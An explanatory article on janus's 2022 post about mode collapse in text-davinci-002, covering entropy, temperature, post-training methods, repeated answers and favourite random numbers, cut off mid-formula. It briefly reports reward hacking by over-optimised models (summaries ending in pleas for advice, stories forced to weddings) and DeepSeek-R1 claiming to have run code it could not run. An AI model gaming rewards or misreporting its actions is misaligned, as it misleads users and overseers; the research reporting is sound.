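# "Mysteries of mode collapse": janus's 2022 post on text-davinci-002 and the correction about how the model was trained

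## The post and the models it compared

"Mysteries of mode collapse" is a 2022 post about the behaviour of text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI then sold to developers. The pseudonymous researcher janus published it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's copy, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), is dated 8 November 2022.

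janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same question, where OpenAI's older model davinci gave widely different ones. The post called this mode collapse. Its first title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", also named a cause: reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers human raters prefer. That was wrong. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by a supervised method, and when janus learned that the model had not gone through RLHF, the last three words of the title went and a correction appeared at the top. The body stayed as it was. Anyone reading the post today has to take "RLHF", wherever it refers to text-davinci-002, as "whatever OpenAI did to this model".

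janus described the post as an "infodump" of observations. Two further sections, on hypotheses and proposed experiments, went into a separate draft, partly to keep the post short and partly because janus saw some benefit in looking at observations alone for a while. The separation is not very clean. The original title was itself a hypothesis, and the text keeps returning to what RLHF might have done to the model.

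Most of the evidence is screenshots. janus used an interface that coloured each token (a word or piece of a word) from green for likely to red for unlikely, and listed alternative completions of the same prompt alongside. For some prompts janus also drew "block multiverse" plots, where a block's height represents the probability of a sequence of tokens. This evidence is good for showing that a behaviour exists but much less useful for estimating how common it is, because janus picked the prompts.

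### Probabilities, entropy and temperature

A language model takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, which vary more when the model spreads its probabilities more widely.

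Suppose the prompt is "My favourite colour is" and only three tokens can follow. One model gives "blue" a probability of 50 per cent, "green" 30 and "red" 20. Another gives them 98, 1.5 and 0.5. Both models rank the colours in the same order, but ten draws from the second have about a four in five chance of all being "blue", while ten draws from the first will almost always include more than one colour.

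Entropy measures this spread. To calculate it, you multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and change the sign (H = −Σ p log₂ p). An entropy of zero would mean complete certainty, and the maximum for three options is 1.58 bits. The first model has an entropy of 1.49 bits, close to the maximum, and the second has 0.16 bits.

Temperature is a setting of the sampling program, and changing it does not change the model. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the first model's probabilities sharpen to 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent, and at 2 they flatten to 41.5, 32.2 and 26.3 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable token. A temperature of 2 lowers the second model's probability for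 "blue" only to 84 per cent, so a model that very strongly favours one token still favours it fairly strongly at a temperature that would noticeably flatten an ordinary model's probabilities. janus got the repeated answers at temperature 1, so the sameness came from the model's own probabilities.

Small differences per token also build up over a whole answer, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 50-token answer made up of the top token at every step will appear about 60 per cent of the time if each of those tokens has a 99 per cent chance, but only about once in a million billion draws if each has a 50 per cent chance.

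### Where the term comes from

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. janus took the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator makes outputs such as pictures of faces, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator can do well by making only a few kinds of convincing face. A 2025 survey, *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, defines mode collapse as a generator's failure to produce outputs as diverse as the real data.

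The borrowed term fits language models loosely, because they aren't trained to fool a second network as a GAN's generator is. janus defined it as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns", which describes the outputs and leaves the mechanism open. Researchers have to infer a GAN's collapse from many sample images, but they can see a language model's collapse partly in its token probabilities. Here the term means that a tuned model puts most of its probability on a few outputs where many would be acceptable.

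In a later review, listed on LessWrong in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus thought the post's biggest contribution was popularising a phrase for the phenomenon in language models. janus also valued it as an example of research that starts by observing a model's open-ended behaviour and draws its questions from those observations. janus called the rest "just a case study", but added after rereading that the post contained more general concepts than the review had first acknowledged.

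The phrase caught on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used it in 2025 for a case in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all produced the same joke about coffee. That stretches the term a little, because three companies' models producing the same output is a different finding from one model repeating itself.

### Base models, tuned models and the three steps of RLHF

davinci is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of existing text. The penalty in this kind of training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If people complete the colour sentence with "blue" half the time, "green" 30 per cent of the time and "red" 20, a model that predicts exactly those shares pays 1.49 bits on average, and no other prediction does better. The overconfident 98, 1.5 and 0.5 would cost 3.36 bits. So a base model has a standing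 reason to keep its probabilities as spread out as the text it learned from.

In janus's view, the text of a prompt to a base model could have appeared in many situations, and each sample follows a different one. janus calls the resulting spread of continuations a multiverse. It is useful for fiction but inconvenient for someone who wants a question answered. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the closing word "Answer" from prompts to davinci steeply reduced the share of usable replies on most of the datasets tested.

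Companies therefore train base models further, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's best-known account of it is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022). It describes RLHF as a three-step process, for which the team hired about 40 contractors.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts and going through the data 16 times. After the first pass, the model began to overfit, getting worse at predicting example answers it had not trained on. The researchers continued because further passes improved the human ratings. Overconfidence would produce this pattern of worse predictions but better ratings, though so would other things. The pattern appeared before any reinforcement learning.

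Contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a second, smaller model, called the reward model, to give every answer a single score, r, so that the preferred answer in a pair scored higher. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other, so an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

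In the last step the researchers trained the fine-tuned model to earn high scores, using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score. Left unchecked, this training can push a model toward answers that please the reward model and nobody else, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. The quantity to maximise is the average of

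r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_SFT(y | x) the probability that the supervised model gives to the answer, π_RL(y | x) the probability under the model in training, and β the strength of the penalty. The version that OpenAI preferred also mixed in some ordinary next-token training, to limit the loss of other abilities.

This formula shows why it was natural to suspect that RLHF caused mode collapse. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it doesn't reward variety. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. With the penalty, and ignoring the extra next-token training, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by one point, and β is 0.2, the higher-scoring answer becomes about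 148 times as likely as the other, even though contractors would barely agree that it was better.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns what RLHF would do to a model that went through it.

### Four models and a mismatched comparison

Four OpenAI models matter for the post. Ye and colleagues set out how they are related, relying on OpenAI's own documentation.

| Model | Starting point | Training |
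|---|---|---|
| davinci | none; the original GPT-3 base model, with 175 billion parameters | next-token prediction |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3; base of the GPT-3.5 series | next-token prediction on ordinary text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME: supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | an improved version of text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |

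The last of these came out in late November 2022, after the post. When janus wrote it, OpenAI had not yet publicly used the name GPT-3.5, and outsiders had little reason to think that text-davinci-002 belonged to a different generation from davinci. The link between the generations is still unclear. Ye and colleagues drew it as a dashed line in their diagram because OpenAI's documentation did not specify how the training of the two series differed.

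This matters because the post mostly compares text-davinci-002 with davinci, which was not its base model. A difference in behaviour between the two could in principle come from the instruction tuning, which janus wanted to study, or from anything OpenAI changed between davinci and code-davinci-002, including the addition of a great deal of source code to the training data.

janus saw the problem. A footnote says that davinci is almost certainly not the base of text-davinci-002 and that code-davinci-002 is the likelier candidate. According to the same footnote, code-davinci-002 usually chose "random" numbers much as davinci did, and its choices appeared to have no correlation with those of text-davinci-002. If so, all the extra training on text and code had barely moved the number preferences, and the comparatively small amount of tuning had moved them a lot.

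That is a good answer for the numbers, where text-davinci-002 strongly favoured certain choices. It does not necessarily apply to the model's repeated answers to questions, which the post compares only with davinci's. Code-davinci-002 probably wasn't the source of those stock replies, since base-model training is unlikely to produce such certainty about one wording. Still, code-davinci-002 was the right control and was available through the same API, so the post could have used it for these answers too.

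Nobody can now fill that gap through OpenAI's API. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire its older completion models six months later. Its retirement list, *Deprecations*, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For code-davinci-002 it gives two dates, 23 March 2023 in one table and 4 January 2024 in another. Microsoft also offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. According to *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had already deployed text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or code-davinci-002 there could keep using them until 14 June 2024.

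The replacements were poor substitutes. OpenAI moved davinci users to a new base model, davinci-002, which despite its name is neither code-davinci-002 nor text-davinci-002. OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown on 28 September 2026. For text-davinci-002, it recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had trained similarly to text-davinci-003. Anyone checking the post's observations of text-davinci-002 therefore has to rely on janus's screenshots and reruns that other people made while the model was still online.

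## Repeated answers and stories that end the same way

### "Are bugs real?"

In the post's first example, janus asked text-davinci-002 a silly question, "Are bugs real?" The model replied that there is no one answer, gave opposing views and concluded that it is up to the individual. Repeating the question produced nearly the same paragraph. The coloured display showed that at most steps a single token had a very high probability, often above 99 per cent, so the replies varied little even at temperature 1. davinci's replies to the same question varied widely.

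janus first guessed that the tuning data contained careful, inoffensive answers to controversial questions, and that this question looked controversial enough to set one off. A commenter on LessWrong had a similar idea, pointing out that the template makes good sense as a reply to "Are ghosts real?" The model was more sensible about some other nouns. It treated bananas, cows and mammals as plainly real.

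Another commenter reran the bugs question and checked the probabilities of the first token. "Yes" had about 38 per cent, "There", which opens the evasive template, had 36, and "B", the start of "Bugs are real", had 12. So the model gave a straight answer about half the time at temperature 1, and every time at temperature 0. Even the evasive answer usually amounted to a yes, with bugs being real under either of two meanings. Someone else had guessed from the post that the evasive answer would appear about 90 per cent of the time, but got the same figures as the first commenter.

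This seriously weakens the example. Even if the remaining 14 per cent all went to one other word, the entropy of the first word would be about 1.8 bits, more than the maximum for a choice among three options. The model had a handful of openings and had not collapsed onto one answer, though the two straight openings led almost every time to the same short sentence. janus's screenshots show the near-certainty after those openings well, but they make the evasive answer look far more dominant than it was.

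The evasion was also easy to remove. With "Please answer clearly and concisely" in front of the question, the model gave a straight answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Asking it to answer "frankly" barely helped, raising the figure from 50 to 55 per cent. The clearer instruction replaced a mixture of stock answers with a single, better one, so the replies were no more varied than before.

### The multiverse

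janus thought that text-davinci-002 had lost something more general than directness: the multiverse, the many continuations that a base model keeps open. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the preface to a collection of janus's essays, describes a base model as a simulator of whatever process wrote the text in front of it. The text rarely contains enough information to identify that process. "Are bugs real?" might come from a child, a conspiracy theorist or a programmer making a joke, and each would lead to a different next line.

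The word alludes to the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a LessWrong post recommending janus's earlier essay on the idea, says the analogy partly inspired Loom, janus's tool for exploring the branches.

According to janus, text-davinci-002 was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore". It gave tiny probabilities to most sensible continuations, including accurate and harmless ones that OpenAI would have had no reason to discourage. The tuning is meant to remove bad answers, which would narrow the range by itself, but that wouldn't explain why these good answers became unlikely too. janus wondered whether it still made sense to call the model's outputs probabilities, and thought its behaviour looked more like that of an agent pursuing a goal.

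One reply accepted the picture but argued that the tuned model still simulates, only with much less uncertainty about which world it is simulating. It is as if the model had been trained on text from a place where people hedge constantly. Both accounts predict repeated answers, so the bugs question can't show which is right.

Base models also lose a little of the variety in human writing, though they are still a good standard for comparison. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three families of open base models with their training text. The study measured how varied the next two to four tokens were after openings of three to five tokens. For the OLMo models, the training text contained the equivalent of 339 distinguishable continuations, while sampling from the models' unaltered probabilities gave 297.

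### A lawyer for LaMDA

janus became properly interested in mode collapse through a comic story. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and LaMDA acquired a lawyer through him. janus had used davinci to write stories narrated by this lawyer. They were "greentexts", a format from internet message boards in which every short line begins with a > sign. davinci took the story to all sorts of places. With text-davinci-002, the narrator kept leaving.

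The tuning data could easily have included a stock answer to "Are bugs real?", but it probably didn't include many greentexts about LaMDA's lawyer, and probably no one at OpenAI wanted those stories to end with a walkout. So janus concluded that the collapse had spread to kinds of text the tuning never covered. A fairly small amount of extra training seemed to have changed how the model handled text in general.

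That argument depends on davinci behaving differently, but in 2023 Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported a rerun in which it mostly behaved the same way. The rerun gave davinci the start of the greentext, up to a line in which the narrator reminds Lemoine that machines are not people and have no rights, and sampled ten continuations at temperature 0.3. In six of them a character left, three got stuck repeating the same few lines, and one did neither.

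How much this weakens janus's example depends on the temperature. At 0.3, a model that gives "blue" a probability of 50 per cent and "green" 30 will output "blue" about 81 per cent of the time. A model for which the walkout is only mildly more likely than other endings could easily produce six walkouts in ten at that setting. The prompt also ends when the conversation has turned sour and leaving is a natural next move. Conjecture did not show that davinci's stories were as uniform as text-davinci-002's at equal temperatures. But the rerun makes it unlikely that tuning created the ending. More likely, davinci already tended to produce it and tuning made it almost certain.

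### Stories that find their way back

janus also tested what happens when someone interferes with the story. The procedure was simple:

1. Let text-davinci-002 write the story at temperature 0.
2. Change a sentence by hand, so that the plot ought to go somewhere else.
3. Delete everything after the change and let the model continue, again at temperature 0.

The new text adapted to the altered sentence and then returned to the old ending. janus called such endings attractors, a term from the study of dynamical systems. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor because a ball released anywhere inside the bowl ends up there.

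A recurring ending is a different kind of evidence from a row of tokens that each have 99 per cent probability. Those probabilities all depend on the text so far, so changing a sentence could in principle change every one of them. If the ending still comes back, the model tends to reach it from many starting points, possibly by very different routes. In a reply to Conjecture, the pseudonymous writer gwern compared this to a grandmaster playing a weak opponent. The grandmaster may have several equally good options at each move, all leading to the same result. Measuring entropy one token at a time would miss this kind of collapse. Conjecture's researcher had tried to compare whole completions instead, using a model that turns texts into points in space, but gave up because it placed similar completions far apart.

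Still, the test is weaker evidence than it looks. At temperature 0, an ending with a 40 per cent chance appears every time if no other ending is more likely, so a return to the old ending does not show that the model had lost the alternatives. One commenter also objected that some of the edits left few reasonable ways for the conversation to continue, for example after a line like "I was kidding". The obvious control would be to run davinci with the same edits at temperature 0, and Conjecture's ten completions suggest that davinci's narrator would often leave too.

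### Two models that went too far

To show where stronger training might lead, janus turned to two earlier OpenAI models that had actually been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Both had been overtrained.

The first wrote summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes samples from a version that researchers had deliberately over-optimised, training it so hard for a high score that the summaries got worse. The samples are long, poor and full of quirks, though they still give the rough gist of each post. janus noticed that they all follow one template, down to recurring misspellings such as "postponees", and tend to end with a plea such as "pls halp".

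A weakness in the reward models may help explain the plea for advice. In one check, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. The smaller reward model correctly preferred the original in only 34 per cent of cases. A model trained against a score like that would soon learn to end by asking for advice.

The other model is known only from an anecdote that Paul Christiano, who had worked on it at OpenAI, told janus. The team rewarded a GPT model for text that another model judged to have positive sentiment. They overdid this, and because wedding parties scored highest, the model ended every story at one. The transitions mostly made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started again at a wedding. Scott Alexander retells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, but he also got it from janus, so it has only one source.

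The two models collapsed in different ways. The summariser always used the same form, but the content still followed the post it was summarising. The wedding model could write many different scenes, but its stories always ended at a wedding. janus contrasted this with text-davinci-002, where different prompts led to different attractors, and suggested that separate attractors might merge into one as training continues.

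Christiano's simpler explanation was that the models were trained on different rewards. If the reward depends on how well an answer addresses a request, the best answer changes with the request. The sentiment reward did not depend on the opening, and weddings scored highest regardless of it. This explains the difference without any merging. Nobody traced either model through its training, so there is no evidence that merging took place.

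janus also read the section break as a possible sign of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text and so keeps more options open. That seems a stretch. A break is also just the quickest way to reach a high-scoring scene before the completion ends.

### Why raising the temperature did not help

janus tried to reduce text-davinci-002's overconfidence by raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. The output changed little at temperature 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9.

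A model can go from repeating itself to producing nonsense, with nothing useful in between. Suppose, for example, that one token has a probability of 99 per cent, a sensible alternative has 0.95 per cent, and the remaining 0.05 per cent is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that would make no sense in context.

| Temperature | Favoured token | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
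| 1 | 99% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | about 88% | about 3% | about 9% |
| 1.9 | about 24% | about 2% | about 74% |

Each nonsense token stays very unlikely, but there are 50,000 of them, and flattening the distribution raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. The sensible alternative gains little, and its share falls between temperatures 1.4 and 1.9. The same mechanism applies to the real model, but its nonsense tokens must have had less weight than the ones in this example, because one bad token in eleven would already have ruined a paragraph at 1.4.

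Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, worked this out in general. They separate precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable text that the model can produce. In real language only a small fraction of tokens is acceptable at most points, but a model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. For a text of L tokens, they prove that precision cannot exceed

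(acceptable texts / all possible texts) × exp(ZL/T)

where Z is the largest gap between the model's raw scores for any two tokens. The first factor is minuscule. The exponential can make up for it at ordinary temperatures, but it shrinks towards 1 as T rises. Recall has a ceiling of the same shape. In the simplified case they analysed, it typically rises a little with temperature, peaks, and then drops below where it started. Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature can only bring out variety that training has left in the model.

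Some models tolerate higher temperatures than text-davinci-002 did. In an experiment on programming problems, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that one model did best at a temperature of 2.6, solving 91 per cent of the problems at least once in 100 attempts, and that its performance dropped steeply near 3. The correct solutions remained similar in structure, though, and at every temperature they were less varied than those from the same model after further training aimed at variety.

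### Christiano's objection

Christiano doubted that the repeated answers needed a deep explanation. He suspected that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answer it would have given at temperature 0, since that answer is the most likely to be right. He wrote that just scaling up all the logits would produce much the same result. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a token, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Doubling every logit has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. Scaling the logits would affect every prompt, including greentexts about lawyers, so collapse on unfamiliar text would not be surprising.

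Multiplying the logits by a single factor cannot explain both of janus's results, the monotonous output at temperature 1.4 and the incoherent text at 1.9. If tuning had tripled the logits, the output at 1.4 would have stayed monotonous, but the output at 1.9 would have matched the base model's at 0.63, which is readable. If tuning had multiplied them by only 1.4, the text might have been incoherent at 1.9, but at 1.4 it would have had all the base model's variety. Christiano did add, though, that tuning obviously did something slightly more sophisticated than scaling, because the tuned model avoided some of the faults of a base model at temperature 0. Conjecture's run of davinci at 0.3 has one of those faults, endless loops.

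Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, described the tuned model as "colder" than older ones at the same temperature setting, which holds up well as a rough description. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) measured this kind of difference in Qwen models that wrote comments on news stories from Reddit. Comments from the instruction-tuned versions varied significantly less in meaning than those from the base versions.

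*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some of a tuned model's layers to their state before post-training. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the model with restored layers gave a wider range of correct answers than the tuned model, with only minor changes in quality. Restoring layers changes the model's probabilities, while raising the temperature only samples more broadly from them.

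Christiano also questioned whether the sameness was a fault. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns it an 80 per cent chance, a base model might answer "Yes" in 80 per cent of samples and "No" in the rest. A good assistant should answer "Probably" every time, so zero entropy would be appropriate. He conceded that text-davinci-002 was not competent enough for this and would more likely answer "Yes" every time, which doesn't convey the uncertainty. He also thought variety was useful in some cases, such as when a person picks the best of several drafts. Most people want a single answer to "Are bugs real?", but this argument is a poor defence of the lawyer story, because a user who asks for ten versions presumably wants ten different stories.

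### Prompts that brought variety back

Not every prompt led to collapse. janus found that questions and instructions, the formats the tuning was meant to improve, were the most prone to it. The model's predictions stayed more varied for text that did not look like a reply to a user. gwern suggested that this was because tuning had removed the uncertainty about who was speaking, which is a large part of a base model's uncertainty. In gwern's example of a Python session, there was no reason for tuning to change the model's uncertainty about what a program would print.

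The right instructions could help too. One commenter got decent greentexts at temperature 1 by starting with "Write a long greentext". Also asking for a fanciful ending worked even at temperature 0.2, and gave an ending similar to one already shown in the discussion. With newer models, changing the language in which a model reasons before it answers can add as much variety as raising the temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing several languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as English alone at temperature 2.

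A model may repeat itself because it has a strong habit or because it has lost the ability to do anything else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the first default collapse and the second loss of steerability. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt gave no direction. With more training, they also stopped taking the other side when told to, and usually could no longer identify which of two answers expressed it. In Llama-3.1, a little training in telling the answers apart raised both abilities from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the model mostly kept its default.

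These experiments deal with opinions, mostly in multiple-choice form, and they push in one direction much harder than a company would. The distinction they draw still fits the post's examples. Four or five words could break text-davinci-002's habit on the bugs question. gwern found that text-davinci-002 would also switch topics and verse forms on request when writing poetry, while its successor, text-davinci-003, produced greeting-card sentiment whatever the instructions.

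## Favourite random numbers

No number is the best answer to a request for a random one, so Christiano's argument that a good assistant should give its best answer every time does not apply here. The model's output can also be compared with an exact standard, since each integer from 0 to 100 should have a probability of about 1 per cent. For both reasons, the number tests are the clearest in janus's post. janus also thought it unlikely that OpenAI's training had directly rewarded a preference for particular numbers.

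### 97, 33 and 42

The main prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the answer with "Ok, the integer is", so that the number came next. janus could then read each number's probability from a single token instead of counting samples. Ian McKenzie, a collaborator, plotted these probabilities for every number in the range. They were fairly even for davinci, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

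Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change text-davinci-002's most likely number, though they could reorder the numbers below it. An entirely different prompt often produced a different favourite. The favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if every number were equally likely. davinci slightly favoured 42 under almost every prompt. Stressing that the number should be random made both models' probabilities more even.

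Both models gave 42 a high probability, but text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers otherwise seemed unrelated to davinci's. This counts against the idea that the tuned model was just davinci at a lower temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which a model ranks its answers, so lowering it would have made davinci converge on 42, not 97.

Training on human ratings works poorly for this kind of request. Because the reward model scores each answer separately, it can't penalize 97 for coming up fifty times in a row. Christiano expected such training to reach a sensible random strategy eventually, but thought it might take orders of magnitude more labels.

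Imitating human answers has a related problem. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy illustrated it by asking what a labeller should write in response to a prompt for a random number between 1 and 10. If one labeller writes 7 and the model trains on that example many times, it learns to answer 7. To learn an even spread, it would need to train on the same request with many different answers.

### Dice and a Python session

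janus noticed a possible flaw in the test. The prompt didn't specify how the answerer came up with the number, and people are poor randomisers. A model that accurately predicts what a person would say should have favourites too. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites a good example from the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka. They pooled four studies that asked people for a number between 0 and 9, and 28.4 per cent of the 1,770 respondents chose 7.

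janus therefore wrote prompts in which the answerer only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 now favoured the highest number. On a six-sided die, a LessWrong commenter found, it gave 6 a probability of more than 73 per cent, where a fair die gives 17. janus concluded that the model was simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter. The second possibility means that the test doesn't fully remove the human element, since people who write about dice often invent the rolls, and an invented roll is probably a six more often than a real one.

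A Python session is a better test, because the numbers in a real one come from a random number generator. When janus formatted the prompt as a Python session, text-davinci-002's distribution became relatively flat, flatter than davinci's but not as flat as code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well.

So text-davinci-002 could still produce a fairly even spread of numbers, and it favoured certain ones mainly when the text looked like a conversation. In the terms Dierking and colleagues use for opinions, the model's default had collapsed but it had not lost the ability.

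Newer models show a similar gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, giving one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet it gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution in a single call.

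The same model chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. When 42 was forbidden, it chose 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Raising the temperature was not a solution, as janus had found with text-davinci-002. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, the gap between the top two options was so large that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

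### A rerun on a model trained with RLHF

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so its release allowed a more direct test of janus's original explanation. One commenter tried the main number prompt on it and found that the spread of its answers was much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's.

In March 2023 Conjecture also reported, in the post that reran the LaMDA story, that text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. The post then compared the entropy of the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts. Two were janus's main number prompt and janus's chat with a friendly AI assistant. The two new prompts were a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number. OpenAI's interface did not return the probability of every token, so Conjecture could only put upper and lower limits on each entropy. No model had consistently higher or lower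 entropy than the others.

Conjecture accepted that text-davinci-002's fine-tuning seemed to have caused collapse on janus's two prompts. It concluded that it knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

The comparison of entropies is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of the prompts imitate a computer's output, and janus had already reported that such a prompt made text-davinci-002's numbers more evenly distributed. Mixing them with conversational prompts would hide a difference that appears only in conversation. However, Conjecture tried rewriting its two new prompts as questions and answers, and early attempts produced no collapse, which is some evidence against this criticism.

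Another prompt asked for a number "uniformly at random". At first, the base model seemed to have the lowest entropy on this prompt, but the model tested was davinci. Commenters pointed out that this was the wrong base model. Conjecture then switched to code-davinci-002 and no longer found a case in which the base model clearly had the lowest entropy. text-davinci-002 had not answered this prompt with a number.

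Conjecture also offered a theoretical reason for its result. The drift penalty in RLHF limits how much the entropy can change, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The mathematics is right, but Conjecture assumed that the penalty keeps a model close to its base model. In OpenAI's published recipe, the penalty keeps the model close to the supervised fine-tuned model, which may already have collapsed. In that case, the penalty would help preserve the collapse.

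### Poems that always rhyme

gwern was not persuaded that text-davinci-003 had escaped mode collapse. Besides the chess grandmaster, gwern's main example of sameness that entropy per token can miss was ChatGPT's poetry.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it seemed to have become surprisingly good at rhyme. After reading more of its poems, gwern could recognise them almost instantly. They had four-line stanzas of very regular length, end rhymes and often a cheerful conclusion. Telling the model not to rhyme had little effect. Many words might have been plausible at each step, so the entropy per token could look normal even though every poem took the same form.

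gwern suspected the raters. Anyone can tell whether a poem rhymes, but judging free verse is harder, so rhyming poems would tend to get better ratings. The model could then do well by sticking to rhymes it had memorised. This is a guess about data that OpenAI hasn't published, but the habit itself was real. gwern later cited an experiment in which Sawicki and colleagues showed GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who rarely rhymed, and asked for another in his style. Only about a quarter of the results broke away from regular, rhyming verse.

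Conjecture's researcher replied that they had not meant janus's results were wrong, and agreed that collapse is hard to measure. The researcher still doubted that RLHF needs special measures to prevent it, citing a remark in an Anthropic paper that the drift penalty may not matter at all. But if the penalty has no effect, it can't be what kept text-davinci-003's numbers varied, which was the post's own theory. gwern answered that OpenAI had mixed some of the original training text back in, which would have much the same effect as a penalty.

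The poems are a strong argument against using entropy per token as a general measure of variety, but they don't affect the result for 97. There, the whole answer is one number, and that number is one token, so the token's entropy measures how much the answers vary. On janus's main prompt, the model trained with RLHF was less collapsed than the one trained without it.

### Sevens from Llama

This evidence comes from a few prompts and models, but larger studies have since found the same pattern in most tuned models. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 requests to six such models, in seven languages and at six temperatures, and found that they often returned the same few numbers.

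One of the six, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which did not help much. It sometimes went through about 40 candidate numbers in a single reply. In more than 60 per cent of replies it suggested using Python's random number function, which it could not run, and it often wrote that it had run it. It also frequently stopped looking for a method and picked a number, often mentioning 42 or 73 as well-known choices.

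West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base models with tuned versions of the same models, which janus's post had not done. They used Meta's Llama-3.1 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from the base model and from each of four tuned versions. The tuned versions all favoured 7, and most were at least ten times further from an even spread than the base model, on a standard statistical measure. Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. Of the four, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone came closest to an even spread.

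Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals more even, but this was because the tuned models tended to avoid repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, while the tuned models' sequences most often contained none. People asked to invent random sequences also avoid repetition.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in games like rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play it against a program that was given the probability of each move and always countered the most likely one. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For Meta's tuned version of the same size, the gap was 50 points.

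### Exact probabilities

Ansari calculated each number's probability directly for models with openly available weights, rather than estimating it by counting answers. Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the result for 1 would also include every 17, because 17 begins with 1.

To compare each result with an even spread, Ansari used total variation distance:

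TV = ½ Σ |p(n) − 1/N|

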